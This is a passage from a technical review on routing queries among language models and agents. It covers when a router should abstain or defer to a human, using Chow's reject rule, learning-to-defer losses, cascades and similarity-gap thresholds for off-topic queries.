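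An oracle accuracy of 82.7% also means that none of the nine models was right on about 17% of queries. The 17% is approximate because some tasks give partial credit. It may also be too high. About two thirds of the test queries involve reading or answering questions, and the graders often compared an answer's wording with a reference, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were phrased differently.

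Even so, these queries limit how many errors better model selection could fix. Out of 1,000 queries, the best router gets about 684 right and 316 wrong. Another model could have answered about 143 of those 316 correctly. No model answered the remaining 173 correctly, so more than half of the router's errors would remain even if it always chose the best model. If the router abstained on exactly those 173, its accuracy on the queries it answered would rise from 68% to 83%. None of the routers in this comparison could abstain, because Lu and colleagues' set-up requires a router to choose a model for every query.

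The share varies with the models and the questions. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, counted the queries that every model failed in three pools:

| Pool | Queries that every model failed | Share implied by the oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| 20 small models | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 12.8% | 10.6% |

The two columns should agree, and Varshney and colleagues do not explain why they differ. The small models have the lowest share in both columns, but they aren't necessarily the most capable, because they answered different questions and a pool of 20 gives each question more chances of a correct answer. The mixed pool included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but its questions included Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. To learn how often its own agents will all fail, a firm has to test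 them on its own queries.

### Choosing among agents

Lu and colleagues and Varshney and colleagues both studied language models answering test questions. With agents, researchers more often score routers against assignment labels.

A request may need several agents at once. Bala (2026), in *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems*, tested this on 3,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The catalogue lists 12 agents that fetch data, analyse it or present the results, and each prompt needs between one and three of them. The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the chosen agents that are suitable, with recall, the share of the suitable agents that the router chose:

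F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a request needs one agent to fetch a series of figures, another to find anomalies in it and a third to plot them. If the router picks only the last two, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

The best router, a fine-tuned embedding model, reached an average F1 of 89.6%. A linear classifier trained on 2,400 labelled prompts reached 71.8%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 41.5% when given the full catalogue and instructions but no labelled examples, about the same as comparing each prompt with the agents' descriptions by cosine similarity (42.6%). When Bala made sure that no test prompt closely resembled a training prompt, the fine-tuned model's score fell by less than 2 points and the linear classifier's fell by 10.

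The classifier's 30-point lead over GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bala generated the correct sets of agents with rules that search for cues in each prompt. A classifier can learn these rules from the examples, but GPT-4o had to guess them, and Bala notes that it often picked a plausible set that differed from the one the rules produced. Still, the result suggests that if a firm has its own conventions about which agent does what, examples of them will help a router more than descriptions of the agents.

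F1 also hid a weakness in the fine-tuned model, which picked every required agent for only 74% of prompts. Bala raised this to 92% by lowering the score an agent needed to be picked and subtracting a small penalty from the scores of expensive agents. The router then picked more unnecessary agents, about one for every four prompts.

All of Bala's routers had to pick an agent, and they picked the highest-scoring one even if every agent scored too low. The benchmark contains only prompts that match at least one agent.

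Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied an office assistant with 110 agents and a total of 584 tools. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose tools from catalogues ranging from 10 agents to all 110. When a request named the tool, for example by asking for a Gmail message, F1 stayed above 90% at every size. When it only described the need, such as emailing the team about a deadline, F1 was 16 to 23 points lower with the full catalogue than with the smallest. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58.2% to 42.1%, mainly because it missed more of the suitable tools. Its recall fell by 18 points and its precision by 8.

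Embedding similarity was useful as a first step. For each request, Gillespie and Perry selected the 20 tools with the most similar descriptions and showed the language model only those. Shortlisting from the full catalogue raised F1 by 10 to 11 points for all three models, but it left out the tools needed for about 9% of requests.

To measure how much a better search could help, Gillespie and Perry also made perfect shortlists, which contained every suitable tool, with the remaining places filled at random. With these shortlists, F1 was 79.0% for the smallest catalogue and 68.8% for the full one. Part of this 10-point drop comes from the scoring. The average request had 1.6 suitable tools in the smallest catalogue and 3.2 in the full one, and a router needs to pick all of them for a perfect score. The rest comes from confusion between similar tools, which a better search can't fix.

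Real requests were harder than the generated ones in the main test. Three linguists labelled 1,435 requests from the assistant's users. On these, the three models scored between 28% and 36% with the full catalogue, and between 44% and 46% with a shortlist. Even with the shortlist, 40% of the real requests got no suitable tool.

The catalogue always included a few general-purpose agents, such as a general assistant and a web search. Without a shortlist, GPT-5.4 wrongly sent a specific request to one of these in 19% of its choices. The shortlist cut this to 4%. An agent that accepts anything can make a missing refuse option hard to notice, because the router can send it any query.

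Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the agents to see whether they completed the work, which neither Bala nor Gillespie and Perry did. Their router, BoundaryRouter, described in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, chooses between only two options, a plain language model (GPT-4o) and a full agent that plans and uses tools. It first runs both on 87 questions and stores their answers and response times, but not which answers were right. For each new query, it retrieves similar stored questions. A language model then compares how the two systems behaved on those questions and chooses which system to use according to fixed criteria.

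On new questions of the same two types, university-style exam questions and tasks for a general assistant, the results were:

| System | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 64% | 4.5 seconds |
| Full agent | 87% | 232 seconds |
| BoundaryRouter | 77% | 92 seconds |

BoundaryRouter takes much less time than the agent, but sending a random 38% of the questions to the agent would also take about 92 seconds on average, and would get about 73% right. The percentages imply that the test had 87 questions, so BoundaryRouter gets three or four more questions right than random routing would.

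When both systems fail, Wang and colleagues count the agent as the correct choice, reasoning that its extra steps give it a better chance of recovering. On the assistant tasks among the stored questions, the agent failed 14 times out of 30 and took more than seven minutes per task on average. Under this rule, a router gets full credit for sending the agent a task that neither system can do, despite the time the agent takes, and would get no credit for refusing.

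### Using more than the wording of the query

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see more than the query, such as the beginning of a model's attempt or its confidence after a first try, but they did not test this. Varshney and colleagues instead use activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. These are available before the model generates its first word, so computing them adds little to the cost of answering (less than 1% in the pool of large models).

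The method works in three steps:

1. An openly available language model processes the query, and the router copies its activations from one layer at the end of the prompt.
2. The router compresses them into a shorter vector.
3. A small network, trained on graded answers, uses this vector to predict each model's chance of answering correctly.

Varshney and colleagues compared this with several routers that use only features of the text:

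| Pool | Best single model | Gain from best text-based router | Gain from activations | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 8.3 points | 10.9 points | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 2.8 points | 4.2 points | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | 89.4% |

Activations did best in every pool, but they beat text by only 0.1 points in the mixed pool. With the large models, the router was still 13 points below the oracle. Accuracy also fell by about 11 points when the router was tested on questions from Humanity's Last Exam after training without them.

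In several cases, another model's activations predicted the answering model's success better than its own activations did. This suggests that activations help mainly by describing the query in more detail, and less by providing information about the answering model's own abilities. If so, the router still has no information beyond the query. Lu and colleagues used embedding models with at most about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Varshney and colleagues took activations from models with 20 to 122 billion. Part of the plateau may therefore come from embeddings that capture too little of the query.

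Activations may be more useful for abstaining than for choosing a model. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong in the mixed pool, the router using activations predicted a higher chance of success for the right one 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the best text-based router. Better predictions made almost no difference to routing there because the models usually succeeded or failed on the same questions. They could matter more if the router were allowed to refuse, but Varshney and colleagues did not test this.

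Another router, described in *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025), uses a small model to predict features of each candidate model's answer, then chooses a candidate based on those predictions. In the reported results, it consistently outperforms conventional routers. But it predicts these features from the query and the candidate's identity, without access to an actual answer.

*RouteWeaver* (2026) describes a router that reads the models' outputs after each step before deciding what to do next. It starts by choosing whether to call one model once, make several calls in sequence, or give different roles to a group of models, and it writes the final answer itself. The outputs provide the kind of evidence that Lu and colleagues recommend, but every call the router learns from costs money, and none of the three modes lets it refuse a query.

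## When is refusing or deferring better than routing?

Ideally, a router would abstain on exactly the queries that no model in its pool can answer correctly, but it can only estimate the chance of success. Refusing a query with a 30% chance of success probably avoids an error but may give up a correct answer, so the decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

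Let a correct answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −w. If the best agent has success probability p, routing the query to that agent is worth, on average,

p − w(1 − p)

This is greater than 0, the value of refusing, when

p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (w = 1), the agent needs a better than 50% chance of being correct. At w = 4, it needs a better than 80% chance. An operator who finds w hard to state can choose the threshold first and calculate w from it. For example, requiring a 95% chance of success before letting an agent make a payment means treating a wrong payment as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good.

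This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition systems. In his version, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c, and the system rejects an input when its chance of error exceeds c. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + w). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for any measure of loss, with the system rejecting an input when the expected loss is at least the penalty for rejecting. This general form suits agents because their failures vary in severity. For example, one agent may fail by wording a letter badly and another by deleting a file, even if both fail 10% of the time.

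With the penalty included, the router's value formula becomes

V(a, x) = p(a, x) − w(1 − p(a, x)) − λ c(a, x)

The penalty also affects the choice among agents. With λ = 2 and no penalty, the employee's question about inherited shares went to the cheap general agent, which had a 0.35 chance of success, compared with 0.55 for the tax agent. With w = 4, the tax agent has the higher value, at −1.65 compared with −2.29 for the general agent. Both values are negative, so the router should send the question to neither.

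Now suppose that the firm also has a human tax expert, who is right 95% of the time and whose time costs 0.7 per query. Leaving aside what the tax agent costs to run, the three options compare as follows:

| w | Route to the tax agent | Defer to the human | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 | Route |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | Defer |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.05 | 0 | Defer |
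| 9 | −3.50 | −0.20 | 0 | Refuse |

At w = 4, for example, routing is worth 0.55 − 4 × 0.45 = −1.25, and deferring is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.7 = 0.05. Deferring becomes better than routing when w passes 0.75. Refusing becomes better than deferring when w passes 5, because the human also makes mistakes. If running the tax agent costs 0.20, the value of routing at w = 0.5 falls from 0.325 to 0.125. Deferring is worth 0.225, so the router should defer.

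As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the router only needs to determine which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But an error matters if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A router could use a separate threshold for each agent. If its estimates for the tax agent are ten points too high, that agent's threshold should be ten points higher. Thresholds may also need adjusting when agents join the pool.

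### Error against coverage

Some operators can't put errors and refusals on one scale, perhaps because errors lose customers' trust and refusals take up staff time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two alternatives that don't need a common scale. The operator can set the highest acceptable error rate among answered queries and answer as many as possible. Or the operator can set the share of queries the system answers, called coverage, and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule: answer when the chance of error is below a threshold and abstain when it is above.

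A router with a coverage target doesn't need probabilities. It only needs a score that ranks queries by how likely they are to fail, and it answers the least risky ones up to the target.

A plot of the error rate at each level of coverage is called an error-coverage curve. As an example, suppose the firm's router sorts 100 old queries by their estimated chance of success and divides them into five groups of 20. The agents it chose got 19, 17, 14, 9 and 1 of them right. If the router answers only the first group, then the first two, and so on, the results are:

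| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Error rate | Total value, w = 0 | Total value, w = 1 | Total value, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 36 | 32 | **20** |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 17% | 50 | **40** | 10 |
| 80% | 59 | 21 | 26% | 59 | 38 | −25 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | **60** | 20 | −100 |

The best coverage is 60% at w = 1 and 40% at w = 4, as expected from Chow's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. The w = 0 column is ordinary accuracy, the number of correct answers out of 100, which is highest at full coverage because wrong answers carry no penalty. Refusing the last 20 queries would prevent 19 errors but lower this score by one, because one of the 20 answers is correct. A router trained or selected for accuracy alone will therefore learn never to refuse. Judging a router only by its error rate on the queries it answers is the opposite mistake,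 because the version that refuses 80% of all queries then looks best.

The first refusals prevent the most errors and lose the fewest correct answers. Going from 100% to 80% coverage prevents 19 errors and loses one correct answer, while going from 60% to 40% prevents 6 errors and loses 14 correct answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's finding that if the share of all queries answered wrongly is plotted against the share rejected, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold c.

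The curve also shows how well the router estimates success. If its estimates were unrelated to success, the error rate in the example would be about 40% at every level of coverage. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected error rate when the coverage target is picked at random, so it includes levels of coverage that no operator would choose.

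### Learning to defer

The human expert's 95% accuracy is an average. The expert may be nearly always right about domestic tax but know little about foreign trusts. Chow's rule can't account for this difference because it assigns the same penalty to every rejection.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for refusing with the loss from the decision the human would make, and called the result learning to defer. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case. To show how the approaches can differ, they give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should predict despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than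 it would based on its own uncertainty alone.

In the firm's terms, let q(x) be the human's chance of answering query x correctly and k the extra cost of asking. Deferring is better than routing when

(1 + w)(q(x) − p(x)) > k

With w = 4 and k = 0.7, deferring is justified only if the human is more than 14 percentage points more likely than the agent to be right, so a low chance that the agent is right is not enough by itself. Suppose the tax agent has a 0.08 chance of answering the family trust question correctly and the human has only a 0.15 chance. The difference is too small to justify deferring, and both chances are so low that the system should refuse.

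Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a single network both to classify inputs and to decide when to defer. The "expert" can be a person or another model, and the method needs examples of the expert's past decisions. The network has one output for each possible label and one more for deferring. Its outputs are converted into shares s that add up to 1, and the loss on a training example is

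−log s(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer)

Training lowers this loss by increasing the share for the correct label and, if the expert was right, the share for deferring. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each label's share becomes its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the share for deferring becomes q/(1 + q). If the best label has a probability of 0.55 and the expert is right with probability q = 0.95, the shares are 0.28 and 0.49, so the network defers. Because both shares have the same denominator, the network defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the best label.

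Mozannar and Sontag also tested a version of Madras and colleagues' loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The model trained with this loss learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring never looked worthwhile.

Another test simulated the expert from people's labels for the same kind of images. The simulated expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. With the new method, the whole system was right 96.3% of the time, and the classifier handled 52% of the images itself. A simpler method, which trains separate models of the classifier's and the expert's reliability and then compares them, reached 95.1%, but its classifier handled 79% of the images. The training did not include a charge for the expert's time. At the firm's prices, the less accurate system would be better, because at w = 4 the extra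 1.2 points of accuracy are worth about 0.06 per image, while the extra deferrals cost about 0.19 per image if each costs 0.7.

Learning to defer extends to several experts. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) develops a family of training losses with one output for each expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) also covers a two-stage version that is the same problem as routing, because the models already exist and training only decides which of them gets each input.

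A single trained function could choose among the firm's three agents, its human expert and a refusal. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of using an expert as a fixed fee β, plus α if the expert makes an error. If α = 1 + w and β is the weighted running cost, minimising this cost is the same as maximising V. Refusing then counts as one more expert, whose cost is always 1.

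### What a consistent loss promises

Developers want to minimise the total loss from the system's decisions, but this is hard to do directly. A small change in a network usually alters no decisions, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the network. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Mao and colleagues call this property necessary. It rules out surrogates that would lead to wrong decisions even with perfect training. However, the definition allows the router to be any function, while a real router is a particular kind of network trained on a limited number of examples. Consistency doesn't determine how many examples are enough, or how well the best network of that kind will perform.

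Consistent methods can still differ in accuracy when training data is limited. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments with 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, their consistent loss gave 70.1% accuracy, while the simpler method of comparing separate reliability estimates, which is also consistent, gave 62.3%.

In a simulation with two groups of data, the expert was reliable on one group and the classifier was linear. The best plan was to defer to the expert on that group and fit the classifier to the other. A loss that had been proved consistent only matched a simpler method. A modified loss, which stopped fitting the classifier to examples the expert got right, beat the simpler method by 6.4 points on average.

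Mao and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees that account for the limits of the network. One of these is realizable consistency: if some router of the chosen kind would have zero cost, minimising the surrogate finds one that does. This would cover a case like the simulation if the groups separated perfectly, but real pools of agents have queries that no agent answers correctly. The guarantee also concerns the whole population of queries, so a router trained on a few thousand of them needs a separate, finite-sample bound.

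### Deciding before or after an answer

A router that sees only the query has to predict how well a model will answer, while a cascade can check the cheap model's answer first. FrugalGPT, an early cascade of language models from 2023, used a small trained model to score each answer and stopped at the first one that scored high enough. In AutoMix, also from 2023, the cheap model checked its own answer before the system decided whether to call a larger one.

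Whether the extra information is worth its price depends on the check. Suppose that w = 4, the tax agent costs 0.20 to run and checking its answer is free. Sending the query straight to the human is worth 0.05. A good check might pass half of the agent's answers, with 95% of those correct, and send the rest to the human. If the human is still right 95% of the time on those, the cascade is worth

0.5 × (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) + 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.20

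A weaker check might pass 60% of the answers, with 85% of those correct. The cascade is then worth −0.03, less than deferring immediately. Neither figure accounts for the effort of undoing any changes the agent made.

*Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey that audits 15 systems and families of methods, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds such systems most credible when their signal is accurate near the decision threshold and requires much less computation than the step it can save. It also warns that many reported savings aren't comparable, because papers differ in whether they count the router, the checks, the discarded answers and the waiting time.

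The simplest rule for a cascade is to continue when the first model's confidence is below a threshold. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues compare this with the best possible rule for two models, which is to continue when

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of being right, and c is the cost of the second model relative to the cost of an error. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right. A confidence threshold depends only on p₁. It works as well as the best rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank queries in the same order, as they do, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every query.

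Routing by a threshold on the first model's confidence can fail badly when the second model is a specialist. On the employee's original question, the general agent has a 0.35 chance of being right and the tax agent 0.55, so routing the question to the tax agent gains 0.20. On the family trust question, the chances are 0.05 and 0.08, so routing gains only 0.03. Since the general agent is less likely to be right about the trust question, any confidence threshold that routes the original question to the tax agent also routes the trust question there.

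Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with two image classifiers: a small general model and a larger model trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the larger model was trained on all the pictures, comparing both models' confidence worked about as well as using a threshold on the small model's confidence alone. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures, the threshold sent it many pictures it was bad at classifying, and comparing both models' confidence worked much better.

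That comparison requires running the second model on everything, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from the first model's output alone. It did better than a confidence threshold with the specialist, and also in two other situations:

- When some training labels were random, both models did equally badly on the affected classes. The small network learned not to waste the second model on them.
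- When rare classes became more common after training, the larger model coped better with them, and the small network learned to pass those pictures on.

The small network does not help if the second model's errors are unpredictable. In one test, the network fitted its training examples closely but did poorly on new ones.

In the test with random labels, "giving up" on a picture meant keeping the first model's answer, because the system had no option to refuse. The formula doesn't account for refusal either, since a gain near zero can mean that both models are almost certainly right or that both are almost certainly wrong. A cascade that can refuse also has to check whether the higher of the two models' chances of being right exceeds w/(1 + w).

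Newer systems combine features of routing and cascading. BEST-Route (2025), as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, estimates how difficult a query is, then either has a small model write several answers and keeps the best, or uses a larger model. RouteLMT (2026), a router for machine translation also covered in their survey, predicts from the query alone how much better the large model's translation would be than the small model's. Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule uses the same quantity.

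### The cost of needless refusals

After a refusal, the employee still has to file a tax return, and may guess the amount or miss the deadline. Giving refusal a value of 0 leaves out this harm. At w = 4, the firm's router answers 40 of the 100 old queries and refuses 60. The agents would have answered 24 of those 60 correctly, so those refusals were needless.

The formula already counts part of this loss, since each needless refusal gives up a correct answer worth 1. If it does further harm, the operator can add a price n. Refusing a query is then worth −np on average, because it is needless with probability p, and routing is better when

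p > w / (1 + w + n)

With w = 4 and n = 1, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The router now also answers the third group of queries, where it is right 70% of the time. Needless refusals fall from 24 to 10, and wrong answers rise from 4 to 10. If an operator prefers the earlier results, their n is lower than 1.

The operator may not be the best judge of how to weigh wrong answers against refusals. The firm could be liable for wrong tax advice, while refusals mostly burden its employees, so it has a reason to refuse too often. Needless refusals are also harder to notice than wrong answers, because ordinary records don't show what the agent would have answered. To count them, the firm has to run its agents on a sample of the refused queries and grade the results.

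Deferring can also harm particular groups in ways that an average doesn't show. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on a system that flags hateful or offensive tweets. They measured the gap between the rates at which it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. This gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert that was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred to this expert by comparing confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.449, about twice the classifier's. An operator therefore needs to measure errors and needless refusals separately for each group of users, with deferral switched on.

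## How can a router tell that no agent fits the query?

Ranking agents by similarity always puts one of them first, even for the question about worming medicine for a dog. To reject such a question, a router needs another rule to decide whether the nearest agent is near enough.

Developers of virtual assistants had this problem before language model agents existed. Their systems sorted each request into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as transferring money or changing the language. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presented 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, and 1,200 that matched none of them. The best classifier found the right intent for 96% of the requests that had one. When it rejected any request whose most likely intent had a probability below a threshold, it identified only 52% of the requests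 that matched no intent.

### Measuring the gap

Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, designed a rejection rule for routers that score each specialist agent's description against the query. The rule depends on how far the highest score stands above the median, the middle score:

g(q) = highest score − median score

If the gap g(q) exceeds a threshold T(K), where K is the number of specialists, the query goes to the specialist with the highest score. Otherwise the router defers to a general service. Suppose the firm has five specialists and uses its general agent as the fallback. With invented scores, two queries might look like this:

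| Query | Tax | Coding | Travel | Hiring | Contracts | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on inherited shares | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Worming medicine for a dog | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the tax question goes to the tax agent and the dog question to the general agent. A minimum for the highest score could not produce this result, because the dog question's highest score (0.68) is above the tax question's (0.62).

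The rule works less well when agents overlap. With three specialists, the median is the second-highest score. If two of the three are tax agents, a question that suits both will have almost no gap between its highest score and the median, and the router will reject it. Srun and colleagues define an on-topic query as one that belongs to exactly one specialist, which leaves out such cases.

### Setting the threshold

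Srun and colleagues noticed that the gaps of off-topic queries widen as the pool grows, so they let the threshold rise with K:

T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K

If c₀ is 0.02 and c₁ is 0.05, the threshold is about 0.07 for three specialists, 0.10 for five and 0.15 for 14. Each doubling of the pool adds the same amount, about 0.035. The constants have to be fitted separately for each scoring model, because models score on different scales. The procedure uses 100 off-topic queries and 14 specialists:

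1. Form every possible pool of three specialists, which gives 364 pools.
2. In each pool, compute the gap for all 100 queries and find their 90th percentile, the value that about 90 of the gaps stay below.
3. Average these values over the pools to get one cut-off for K = 3.
4. Do the same for pools of four to eight specialists, then choose the c₀ and c₁ that best fit the six cut-offs.

The threshold therefore lets through about 10% of the off-topic queries used to set it. Fitting the threshold requires no on-topic queries, although Srun and colleagues used some to choose the percentile. The 95th percentile gave a slightly better average of the two success rates (89.4% compared with 88.6%), but they chose the 90th because it rejected fewer queries that a specialist should have handled.

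They tested the formula on pools of 10, 12 and 14 agents, sizes not used to fit it. However, all 14 specialists had appeared in the smaller pools. The test shows that the formula extends to larger pools, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar agents. A firm with only three agents could not follow the procedure, because it could not form pools of different sizes.

### What happens as the pool grows

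The specialists in the main experiment were subjects, such as astronomy and abstract algebra, from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Language models used sample questions to write a description of 40 to 60 words for each subject. The test used 100 other questions per subject and 300 off-topic queries, half from bank customers and half from Larson and colleagues' collection.

Srun and colleagues tested 14 scoring models of three kinds. Bi-encoders embed the query and the description separately and compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity. Cross-encoders read the two texts together and output a single score, which takes longer because the router has to run the model once per description. ColBERT models keep a vector for each word or part of a word, and match each query vector to the most similar vector in the description.

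For one model of each kind, they compared the rising threshold with a fixed one, set for three specialists and never changed. With 14 specialists, the results were:

| Scoring model | Off-topic queries rejected: fixed | Rising | On-topic queries sent to the right specialist: fixed | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 (bi-encoder) | 32% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| Reason-ModernColBERT | 66% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
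| Qwen3-Reranker-4B (cross-encoder) | 46% | 81% | 83% | 82% |

The fixed threshold let through 3% to 11% of off-topic queries with three specialists, but 34% to 68% with 14. The rising threshold rejected 28 to 40 percentage points more of the off-topic queries, but sent 1 to 5 points fewer of the on-topic queries to the right specialist.

This failure barely shows in overall accuracy, which was only 2 to 5 points lower with the fixed threshold because 1,400 of the 1,700 test queries were on topic. The mix of queries also affects whether the rising threshold is worth using. With the bi-encoder, it rejected 120 more off-topic queries but correctly routed 70 fewer on-topic ones, so it would lower that router's accuracy if off-topic queries made up less than about 11% of the total. For the cross-encoder, the break-even share is about 3%. An operator who considers a wrong answer worse than a needless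 deferral, as in the cost-based threshold described earlier, would accept the rising threshold at lower shares.

### Why the gaps widen

Srun and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open, but a plausible one is that the highest of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores. No specialist suits an off-topic query, so its scores differ largely by chance. Suppose each score independently has a 3.5% chance of exceeding some fixed level. With three specialists, at least one score exceeds that level for 1 − 0.965³, or about 10%, of off-topic queries. With 14, the share is 1 − 0.965¹⁴, or about 39%.

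Using the median adds to the effect. With three scores, the median is the second-highest, but with 14 it is halfway between the seventh and eighth, so the highest score can be further above it. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, a threshold that let through 10% of off-topic queries at K = 3 would let through about half at K = 14, which is within the measured range. The average gap would also grow roughly in line with ln K. Srun and colleagues chose the logarithm because it was a simple fit to their data and did not try other curves.

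Face recognition provides better evidence for this explanation, because police searches compare one photo with a large gallery that may not include the person. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, cite a study in which adding people to the gallery raised the scores of wrong matches but hardly changed those of right ones. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) says that a fixed rejection threshold is ineffective because what counts as unknown changes as more people are enrolled.

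A larger pool also makes it harder to choose the right agent when there is one. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, 2019) found that the share of searches ranking the right person first fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) proves that the chance of retrieving the one relevant tool from a library falls with every irrelevant tool added, if the irrelevant tools' scores are independent and overlap with the relevant tool's. For example, if the right tool's score is high enough to beat any one wrong tool 99% of the time, it ranks first 98% of the time among three tools and 88% among 14.

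Real agents' scores are probably not independent, so which agents join the pool matters as well as how many. Argueta and colleagues report that in face search, doubling the number of men in a gallery makes little difference to a search for a woman. ADAPT's threshold, however, depends only on the number of agents, K. When the pool grew from 10 to 12 specialists, the bi-encoder's rejection rate fell from 89% to 73% despite the higher threshold, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. The new specialists were marketing and sociology, and marketing is probably closer to bank customers' questions than most of the other subjects. An operator should therefore recheck the threshold after adding an agent whose subject is close to queries the router ought to reject.

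### Medical specialists

Srun and colleagues then tried the same constants on 60 questions from each of nine medical specialties. The off-topic queries were exam questions about US history, abstract algebra, business ethics and marketing. This change was useful because the off-topic queries in the first experiment were customer requests while the on-topic ones were exam questions, so the router might have been separating them partly by style.

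With all nine specialties in the pool, the six scoring models in this test rejected 74% to 99% of off-topic queries but sent only 36% to 66% of medical questions to the right specialty. The bi-encoder from the first experiment had both the highest rejection rate (99%) and the lowest routing accuracy (36%). After refitting on the medical specialties, it rejected 91% of off-topic queries and routed 48% of medical questions correctly. Overlap between specialties probably explains some of the low figures, since a gap is a poor signal when several agents are close to a query.

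Accuracy should also be compared with that of a router that sends every query to the fallback. With three medical specialties, such a router would score 62.5%, because 300 of the 480 test queries were off topic. Qwen3-Reranker-4B scored 62.3% with those specialties, although it was the most accurate router with three academic subjects.

Srun and colleagues expect the method to reach a limit as pools grow, because the gaps of on-topic and off-topic queries move closer together and eventually overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. Pools of up to 14 academic and nine medical specialists don't show where that happens, and they are much smaller than the 110-agent pool of the office assistant discussed earlier. The researchers suggest sorting the specialists into groups and choosing a group first, then a specialist within it, but they have not tested this. The first step would need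 its own rejection rule, because one group will always rank first even when none fits the query.

### Other ways to choose nobody

A language model can act as the router and answer "none". Srun and colleagues gave six models the query and all the specialists' descriptions, and told them to answer −1 if no specialist matched. With 14 specialists, Llama 3.1 8B answered −1 for only 26% of off-topic queries. Qwen3 32B, the largest and most recent of the six, was the most accurate router in the experiment, at 86.9%. The best model that produces scores reached 82.5% and was about 30 times faster. A stronger language model might do better, and so might a better prompt, since Srun and colleagues tried only one. But these routers do not produce scores, so an operator cannot reduce wrong answers by raising a threshold.

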